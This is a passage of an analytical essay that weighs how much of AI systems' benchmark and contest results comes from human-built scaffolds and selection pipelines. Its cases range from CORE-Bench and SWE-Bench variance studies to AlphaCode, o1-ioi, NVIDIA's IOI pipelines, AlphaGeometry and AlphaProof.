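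Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, argue that performance belongs to the pairing of model and harness. CORE-Bench supports them. Nadgir and colleagues ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds each, on 39 tasks. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Model | Its developer's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
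|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

CORE-Agent was the best of the three scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4, which scored about 44 points lower with it than with Codex CLI. Each combination of model and scaffold was run only once, and the amount of reasoning allowed varied between combinations, but neither explains a gap that large. GPT-5.4 had the same reasoning setting in Codex CLI and CORE-Agent.

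The logs help explain it. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a graph in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. In CORE-Agent it often did so after giving up on the original code, and these fallback readings were right only about half the time. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but its results differed between the two scaffolds on 12 of them. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the available routes to a solution and the model determines how well it uses them.

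### What a share of variance means

Studies that test more combinations of models and scaffolds often report shares of variance, or how much of the spread in the results is associated with each factor. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The remaining 65% came from particular combinations of task, model and scaffold, and from chance.

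The 0.3% reflects only the differences between the three scaffolds, so it isn't the human share of the result. All three are generic coding harnesses. One offers a single command-line tool, and the others add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Anything they have in common contributes nothing to the variance, however much it improves the results, and nobody ran the models without a scaffold. Two of the models also solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The third, Inkling, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%, depending on the scaffold.

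The percentages are small partly because the calculation includes differences between tasks. Averaging the results of the same runs over tasks first gives nine overall scores. The model accounts for about 80% of the variance in these scores, the scaffold for 9%, and particular pairings of the two for 11%.

Shares of variance also depend on which models the researchers include. In the invented table, the model accounts for 83% of the variance, the scaffold for 11% and the interaction for 6%. If the researchers replaced the weak model with one that scores 72 without the scaffold and 77 with it, the model's share would fall to 14% and the scaffold's would rise to 86%, because the two models would be almost equal. The strong model would still score 70 and 75, and its designers' contribution would be the same.

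When several models are each tested in several scaffolds, the scaffold may explain more of the variance than the model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. They ran each combination only once and warn readers to consider only which figure is larger, not the exact values.

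Wang and Huang cite two studies that report much larger effects. One is Starace's comparison on GAIA, the source of the 28-point difference. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with up to three attempts at each, and registered his predictions beforehand. He measured the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for each model at two difficulty levels, and 28 points was the largest of the ten gaps. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in a simple reason-and-act loop and 84% in a scaffold that gave planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the gap was 6 points.

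Two details weaken the 28-point figure. It excludes runs that a software fault on the provider's side spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool. The two scaffolds with identical tools had nearly the same estimated effect for Opus, so the tools may explain a good part of the gap.

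The other study, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the ranking of two leading models reversed. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
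| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. But Claude goes from 8 percentage points ahead in OpenHands to 30 behind in PI, and a swing that large is harder to dismiss as chance.

This result is compatible with a tiny average effect of the harness. Li's team ran five models in these four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. Across the resulting 20 scores, the model accounts for about 88% of the variance, the harness for 2% and particular pairings of the two for 10%. Claude solves 17 fewer tasks with PI than with OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra solves seven more, and such effects partly cancel in the average. The harness's small share therefore means that no harness was much better for all the models, though the choice may still have mattered for individual models.

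Li and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never returned, though GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. This rule ended 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept sending an incomplete editing command. Like Anthropic's fix for file paths, these defaults are routine software engineering, so large scaffold effects alone are not evidence for the smuggled-intelligence objection.

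The crossings also don't establish that scaffolds always matter less as models improve. Mingbird's results resemble the invented table in that its lead over the best rival was 0.55 with the smallest model and at most 0.13 with three larger ones. But Wang and Huang had only one model of each size and say that their experiment cannot show how the effect changes with size. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions he found his largest gap with the most capable Anthropic model.

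A model and harness that work well together on one benchmark may not do so on another. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each of four models in each of four harnesses and measured how often runs ended normally with something the grader could assess. From each pairing's rate, they subtracted the model's average and the harness's average, then added back the overall average. The remainder is the pairing's own effect, which is positive if the two work together better than their averages predict and negative if they work together worse. For some pairings, the sign changed from one benchmark to another.

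### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper took a more ambitious approach. He proposed a single measure in which what the builders supplied counts against a system's score from the start. For one task and one course of training, its central part is

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is a required level of performance, weighted by how much the task matters. Priors are what the system contains at the start, and experience is what it learns after that. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution neither priors nor experience supplies. The full measure averages over possible courses of training, weighted by their probability, and then over a range of tasks. A system scores highly if it reaches the required skill on unfamiliar problems with few priors and little experience.

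Chollet defines the last three terms by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. One system's scaffold supplies 800 of those bits and its training examples supply another 100, which leaves 100. Its priors are 0.8, its experience 0.1 and its generalization difficulty 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Another system starts with 100 bits and gets 300 from examples, which leaves 600. Its ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Both systems perform the task equally well, but the second scores more than 13 times as high on this measure.

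Generalization difficulty takes the starting state into account because of what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Suppose the college's programmer foresees that an examiner will depend on the ferry and writes a rule for that case. When the ferry is cancelled, the situation is new to the program but not to the programmer. The program appears to have generalized if one considers only its own history, but it has not under the developer-aware definition, because the programmer did the generalizing in advance.

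This measure addresses the objection more directly than any of the experimental tests, because it concerns how much of the solution people supplied, not merely how far the score would fall without them. It also covers help that entered through training, which an ablation of the scaffold would not detect, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems gets less credit for solving the next one.

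Nobody can yet calculate the human share with this formula for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program for a given job. Compression software can give an upper limit on the program's length, but the formula depends on differences between lengths, and upper limits on two lengths don't establish the difference between them. For a task such as repairing a large piece of software, nobody could even write down the set of acceptable solutions from which to pick the shortest.

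The starting state is just as hard to assess. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, and no known method can measure how many of the 1,000 bits they already contain. Outsiders often do not know what was in the training data. The score also depends on which tasks someone chooses to include and how they weight each one.

Researchers can keep test tasks secret from developers as well as from their systems, and choose tasks that require little background knowledge. This limits the help people could have given in advance, but the result is an ordinary test score, which doesn't measure the human share.

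## What did hand-built strategies add in programming contests?

Organisers of programming contests keep the problems secret until the start, so nobody can write the solutions into an entry beforehand. Hidden tests decide whether each submitted program works. Developers can still build in strategies based on the contest's scoring rules and methods for choosing which of many candidate programs to submit. Several developers have published scores with and without these strategies, so part of the human contribution can be measured.

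### AlphaCode

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the level of a median competitor on Codeforces, a website that runs regular contests. Its designers put a language model inside a four-step procedure:

1. The model writes a huge number of programs for the problem.
2. The scaffold runs each program on the worked examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail.
3. It runs the survivors on further inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
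4. It submits ten programs, taking one from each cluster and starting with the largest.

Accounts of the number of programs differ. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives up to a million per problem. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) gives about 100,000 for AlphaCode and a million for its successor, AlphaCode 2, which beat 85% of participants.

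To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose the model has one chance in 100,000 of writing a correct program. A million attempts should then produce about ten correct programs. If one wrong program in a thousand happens to pass the examples, about 1,000 wrong ones will pass too, and ten random picks would include a correct program less than 10% of the time. But the correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways, so the ten correct programs may well form one of the largest clusters.

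AlphaCode's designers supplied a way to find a good program, but no ideas for solving any particular problem. Still, a human competitor of the same rank can usually tell a promising program from a hopeless one without writing a million drafts. Filtering and clustering made up for the model's lack of this judgement.

### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth 100 points, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The organisers divide each problem into subtasks with their own points. One subtask might ask for the shortest route through ten towns and another for the shortest route through 200,000, so a slow program that tries every route still earns some points. A contestant's score uses their best result on each subtask.

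OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. The strategy around the model had six steps:

1. People split each problem into its subtasks, using the official scoring guide, and made a separate version of the problem statement for each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (OpenAI's paper also gives this figure as 10,000 per problem.)
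3. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The scaffold kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, up to 256 inputs.
4. The scaffold clustered the candidate programs by their outputs on these inputs.
5. It scored each candidate using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its members, less a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI set the weights by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads.
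6. It submitted programs for one subtask after another in rotation, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

In the last step, once the system had solved the small version, it could also use that program's outputs to check candidates for the large version. A program for 200,000 towns must also be right for ten, so the system could reject any candidate that disagreed with those outputs.

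In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and placed in the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that submitting 50 random samples per problem would have averaged 156 points. By that comparison, the selection rules added 57 points, about a quarter of o1-ioi's score. Both approaches used the subtask splitting, the special training and the thousands of samples, so the difference does not measure everything people contributed.

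OpenAI also submitted up to 10,000 of o1-ioi's programs per problem, with no selection strategy, and scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs worth another 149 points that the strategy did not select. It lost many of its points because it could not identify its own correct answers. The 362 is not a contest result, because contestants cannot use the official judge this way.

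In simulated Codeforces contests, the simplest part of the strategy contributed most. It rejected programs that failed the public examples, a check any beginner knows to run before submitting. On Codeforces, which uses a rating scale like that of chess, o1-ioi rated 1807 with no strategy. The filter raised this to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so the filter accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained.

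The objection from the first section only partly applies to o1-ioi. Its designers built their knowledge of how the IOI awards points into the system, but they fixed the strategy before anyone outside the organising team had seen the problems. The model produced the algorithms, while the designers took over the choice of what to submit, which is part of a contestant's skill and was worth 57 points here.

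### What o3 made unnecessary

OpenAI trained its next model, o3, with more reinforcement learning. An early version reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without o1-ioi's strategy. OpenAI tested a later version on the 2024 olympiad problems after the contest, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI concluded that the techniques o3 had learned in training "eliminated the need for the hand-engineered clustering and selection pipelines".

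That is correct for reaching a gold-medal score. Without the strategy, o3's Codeforces rating is 917 points higher than o1-ioi's, more than twice what the strategy added to o1-ioi. But o3 is a different model with different training, so its score is not evidence against the 57 points the pipeline added to o1-ioi. The pipeline might also have helped o3, which still missed about 200 of the 600 points. Testing this would require running o3 inside the old pipeline, and OpenAI reports no such run.

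People also chose the rule for selecting programs. OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This rule is much simpler than o1-ioi's, but its benefit is unclear because OpenAI gives no score for 50 random picks from o3. With another model, Samadi and colleagues scored 277 at IOI 2025 by submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, and 300 by submitting random picks.

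The most interesting change is that when answers were hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the fast program intended for submission. In OpenAI's published example, it generated random strings of up to four letters and ran both programs on them to look for disagreements. This resembles o1-ioi's use of a solved small subtask as an answer key, but o3 did it without anyone building the step into a scaffold.

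Competitive programmers have long used the same check, so o3's training text may have included it. OpenAI says the strategy emerged from reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot verify this without the training data. In either case, the model itself determined when to use the check and wrote the code for it.

### Lighter scaffolds in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's later entries used less contest-specific engineering, as Sutton predicted in "The Bitter Lesson". At IOI 2025 its system scored 533.29 points and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the contest. A light scaffold used another model and a basic heuristic to choose among their programs. The best of the models had just reached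 a gold-medal score in olympiad mathematics. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any scaffold his team could design.

A month later OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best university team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the system chose its submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison (2025)). GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model decided which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. The models could compile and run code but had no internet access.

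The important word in Rohaninejad's statement is "bespoke". Someone still had to combine two models, assign one to choose among solutions, and connect both to a machine that runs code. But this setup would suit almost any programming task, and a model made the choices that o1-ioi had made using reranking weights set by people. If the description is accurate, the smuggled-intelligence objection hardly applies here, except to whatever preparation went into training.

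Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems at the same finals. Its set-up seems to have been more elaborate, since SQ Magazine describes several Gemini agents that worked on the problems independently, ran their code and improved their solutions in rounds.

By 2026 OpenAI's systems were ahead of every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points. That is the maximum score, based on the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model with a small harness to scale computation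 during the contest. It had no internet access, and it took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve problem D.

AtCoder's other division is for heuristic problems, which have no known perfect answer, so whoever gets closest wins. OpenAI came second in that division in 2025. It won in 2026, although the organisers had chosen a problem they hoped would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

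Engineered agents have also done well on heuristic problems. ALE-Agent, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built around several other companies' models, took first place against 804 people in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Sakana reports in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that an earlier version placed 21st among about 1,000 in May 2025. Both the agent and the available models may have improved between the two contests, so the rise cannot be credited to Sakana's engineering alone.

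### Pipelines that still help open-weight models

Researchers at NVIDIA have published much more detail about their contest systems, which use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their results show large gains from pipelines long after OpenAI stopped using the one built for o1-ioi.

Samadi and colleagues built the first system, GenCluster. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask of IOI 2025 and clustered them much as OpenAI had done. They then added a tournament in which one program from each cluster played about ten matches against programs from other clusters. In each match, the same model read both programs and picked the better one. The scaffold submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins. The table shows the results of different ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same pool of programs.

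| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the other programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the program that had the longest reasoning | 446.75 |

Taking the largest clusters first, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. On problems this hard, correct programs are rare, and many wrong ones can share a mistake. Nearly all the improvement came with the tournament, which the model itself judged. People contributed the idea of a tournament and the rules for running it, neither of which includes anything about how to solve a programming problem.

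The full version scored about 147 points more than random selection and passed the gold-medal threshold of 438.3 by eight points. That margin is less secure than the gain over random selection. The score comes from a single run, and the team compared its selection methods on the same six problems, so the best one may have benefited from luck. The full version also used many tokens, about 7.3 billion to write the programs and as many again for the tournament.

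In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar score with a much smaller model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. For each subtask, the model writes 40 programs a round for up to 50 rounds. Each new prompt includes the official verdicts on earlier submissions and lessons from other subtasks that went well. The system scored 439.28 at IOI 2025, less than a point above the gold threshold.

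At ICPC 2025 the same model solved 10 of the 12 problems, which Yang and colleagues count as a fourth-place gold medal. They generated up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted them after some initial filtering. Eight of the problems needed no more than 100 submissions. The real contest breaks ties by total time, adding 20 minutes for each wrong submission on a problem the team goes on to solve, so the number of problems solved is a better guide to this result than the medal.

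NVIDIA's most thorough study is by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They trained two models, Nano and the much larger Ultra, on worked solutions to 22,000 contest problems and gave Nano some reinforcement learning as well. They then placed both in a pipeline called GenCorrect, which repeats the following steps five times for each problem:

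1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The scaffold groups programs with similar code and submits one from each of ten groups.
3. The official judge returns a score for every subtask.
4. The next prompt includes these scores and several of the earlier programs, with an instruction to pick one unsolved subtask and work on that.

The five rounds use exactly the 50 submissions that the rules allow. The table gives the IOI 2025 scores at each stage.

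| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem, before contest training | 130 | 273 |
| One program per problem, after contest training | 291 | 304 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |
| 200 programs per problem, all judged, without GenCorrect | 461 | 505 |

GenCorrect added 177 points to Nano's score and 198 to Ultra's, so in this case the stronger model gained more. In the last row, the judge marks all 200 independent attempts and the best result on each subtask counts, which gives almost the same scores as GenCorrect. GenCorrect mainly lets the models reach these scores with 50 submissions instead of 200, though it generates up to 1,000 programs to do so. Human contestants can also learn from their scores during the contest.

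Ficek's team wrote GenCorrect's rule for choosing a program from each group by hand, and it shows how little expert insight such a component may need. The rule ranks programs first by whether they compile, then by whether they look complete, then by length, with longer ones first, and finally by how many candidates have identical code. It counts a main function as one sign of completeness, although the team's prompt asks the model to leave that function out. The rule may help to discard broken programs, but it cannot identify a good algorithm.

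For IOI 2026, the team trained Ultra on solutions from a better model and compressed it to run 3.7 times as fast. Compression lowered its score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% with one program per problem, but the team accepted the lower score because the pipeline could use the extra programs that the faster model produced. They also increased the last round to 1,000 candidates and ranked them using test inputs and a scoring script that the model wrote.

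Ficek and colleagues ran this system during the contest, unofficially and without supervision, on up to 760 GPUs. It had the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4, while the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. People's Daily Online confirms Xu's score in *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

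The special adaptations may have added little. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard GenCorrect pipeline averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score falls within that range. Its builders had finished the standard pipeline before the 2026 problems existed, so these scores are also some evidence that it transfers to new problems. However, the contest was a familiar one, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

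### What the companies left undisclosed

OpenAI published o1-ioi's strategy in detail but has released much less about its successors. Samadi and colleagues note that it disclosed neither its method nor how much computation it used for IOI 2025, and they make a similar complaint about OpenAI's and Google's ICPC systems. The size of Minaiev's "small harness" at AtCoder also doesn't show how much computation was used, since a few lines of code can request a million programs from a model. The amount of computation matters for comparing costs, but the missing details about selection and training matter more for judging how much humans contributed.

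Descriptions of the training also conflict. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it did not train its systems for individual contests, and lists the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final among those contests. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* calls the entrant in that final a specially adapted model. Both could be true if OpenAI had adapted the model to hard reasoning in general, but outsiders cannot tell without a description of its training.

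Independent tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, provide a partial check. It gave 40 models the olympiad's problems in a plain agent. Each model received the problem statement, a sample grader and one example, and could write and run code, but had no access to the internet, hidden tests or feedback from submissions. On the 2026 problems, the average score was 52.88%. OpenAI's Astra and another model, Terra, scored 100%, even though the contest took place after their training data ended. NVIDIA's live system, with its selection rules and 760 GPUs, had scored 89% on the same problems. As in Jung and Son's Battleship experiment, a strong enough model with a simple scaffold did better than a weaker model with an elaborate one.

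A smaller test from November 2026 shows that even these models depend on a few general tools. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易), reports a test in which three models were each given a Codeforces problem statement in a single prompt. The problem was about a two-player game, and only one of 519 contestants had solved it five days earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both programs matched a slow checking program on 10,000 small cases and agreed with each other on six large ones, but the testers did not submit them to Codeforces.

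The third model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a guess about which positions win. It returned a command to write a brute-force program and test the guess on the examples, much as o3 had learned to do. The testers had switched off its tools for that run, so the command never ran and Claude submitted no solution.

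## Which part of olympiad mathematics did people do for the systems?

In programming contests, the designers mainly contributed a method for choosing which of the model's programs to submit. Choosing among written proofs is harder because test cases can't show that a proof is wrong. Until 2025, the developers of the leading mathematics systems avoided this problem by using formal languages, in which a conventional program can check every step. People had to translate the problems into these languages, and in geometry they also wrote the program that did most of the reasoning.

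The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. Each problem is worth seven points, and most ask for a proof.

### AlphaGeometry and its deduction engine

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that joins two programs. A deduction engine starts from the facts in a problem and applies hand-written rules, such as "if these statements are true, so is this one", until it proves the goal or can derive no new facts. If it gets stuck, a small language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again.

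The paper's introductory example is a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine applies its rules to the triangle and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now knows that BD = DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, and AB = AC, so all three pairs of sides are equal and the triangles are congruent.
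4. The angle at B in one triangle therefore equals the angle at C in the other. Since D lies on BC, these are the two angles in the question.

Olympiad problems need much longer chains of deduction, and often several extra points. AlphaGeometry added three for Problem 3 of IMO 2015.

The engine gets much of its power from algebra. It writes facts about angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them together. For instance, it deduces that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d are both halfway between a and c.

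Trinh's team trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts behind it. Some proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion. Those points became the model's examples of useful additions, and about 9 million of its 100 million training proofs contained one. The model thus learned a skill that no one had written down, but people had built the engine that produced its examples.

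Trinh and colleagues tested different versions of the system on 30 IMO problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine without the algebra | 7 |
| Full engine | 14 |
| Full engine, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with extra points from human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the language model, the engine solved 11 more problems than it did alone, and seven more than it did with heuristics for adding points that earlier researchers had devised. GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs. On these figures, the engine and the trained model were both necessary, and the model contributed substantially.

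People had also chosen problems that suited the engine. They translated each one by hand into a language that can express only about 75% of IMO geometry problems, even excluding combinatorial geometry. AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, which has a more expressive language, a faster engine and several language models, solved 84%.

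### Solving the same problems without a language model

The ablation compared AlphaGeometry with alternatives its own developers had tried. Other researchers soon found better alternatives. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used an algebraic procedure that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. The procedure turns the diagram into coordinates and the facts into polynomial equations, then checks whether the conclusion follows from them.

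The isosceles triangle shows the difference. With B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y), the condition AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to x = 1. The angles at B and C are equal if the sides BA and CA are equally steep, which means y/x = y/(2 − x), or 2y(1 − x) = 0. This holds when x = 1, which completes the proof. It doesn't use the midpoint, which was all the language model contributed to the other proof.

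Trinh's team had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the problems. They also ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine on a laptop, with five minutes per problem, and the two solved 21 between them. The average bronze medallist would solve 19.3 of the 30 and the average silver medallist 22.9. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

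Unlike Wu's method, AlphaGeometry produces a proof that a person can read. HAGeo, a later system described in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), keeps AlphaGeometry's general design but replaces the language model with a short list of rules. The program calculates where everything lies in an accurate drawing and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that pass through one point or a midpoint that falls on a circle. It adds a random selection of these points, runs the engine, and starts again with another selection if that fails, up to 4,096 times.

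HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. A version that added points at random, with no preference for coincidences, solved 25. Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24.

This looks like a test of replacing the language model with a script, and random choice did as well as the model. But Duan's team also rewrote the engine to run about 20 times as fast and made it detect when two differently defined points are the same. With a faster engine, a system can make many more bad guesses and still find a proof in time. These results therefore don't show how well random points would have done in AlphaGeometry's own engine.

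Even so, the results change what we can infer about AlphaGeometry's language model from its score. For most of the 30 problems, choosing the extra points took no special insight, as long as an engine could work out the consequences of thousands of guesses. People wrote that engine, and it did every deduction in the proofs. The objection therefore applies to a large part of the result.

Choosing points is not always easy. Duan and colleagues assembled a larger set of 409 problems, which users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. They found that the original 30 problems were easier than average. Of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher, random points solved three and HAGeo's rules solved nine, with 8,192 attempts each. AlphaGeometry solved two, but with a much smaller search than Trinh's team had used. Neither the human-written rules nor the model provided a good way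 to choose points on problems this hard.

### AlphaProof and the translation into Lean

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems, the level of a silver medallist. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later described AlphaProof in detail in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

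Experts translated the five non-geometry contest problems by hand into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because AlphaProof could not process them in English. AlphaProof also writes its proofs in Lean. A neural network proposes the next step, a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero explores the promising sequences, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow logically. Before the contest, the network was trained on about 80 million formal problems that a Gemini model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language.

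Problem 1 asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. If α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. If α = 1, the sum for n = 2 is 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

A translator has to state exactly which numbers α and n may be, and what rounding and divisibility mean. A mistake here could remove the hard part. If the Lean version allowed only whole numbers for α, the sum would be α × n(n + 1)/2, and a few lines of algebra would finish the proof. If α can be any real number, a candidate such as α = 2.01 meets the condition for every n up to 99 and first fails at n = 100. The proof has to rule out all such numbers at once, and a faithful translation doesn't show how to do that.

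The experts who translated the problems put a placeholder where the answer would go, and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers using a programming tool and some hand-written examples. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest in the contest.

A side experiment by Hubert and colleagues helps to show how much the human translators contributed. Their automatic translator correctly handled Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so a program could have done the translation for every problem that earned points. Combinatorics was harder to translate. The experts failed to translate Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, on the first day, and in an earlier test on 50 representative IMO problems, the automatic translator got 81.3% of the algebra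 problems right at the first attempt but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems in the contest, even after people had translated them into Lean.

The developers also helped through the test-time strategy. For each problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. People had prepared 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant, to show Gemini what to produce. They drew on strategies that the mathematician George Pólya recommended to human problem solvers. On 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with search alone and 58.3% with this extra training and far more computation.

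The human idea produced a large gain, but it is advice on how to approach a problem and contains no solutions. The team had also frozen the system before the contest, so nobody could adapt it to the new problems. Two independent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all three of AlphaProof's proofs full marks. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below gold. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, so the score would not have counted under the students' time limits.

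### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, the systems no longer needed human translation. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Their models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Official IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

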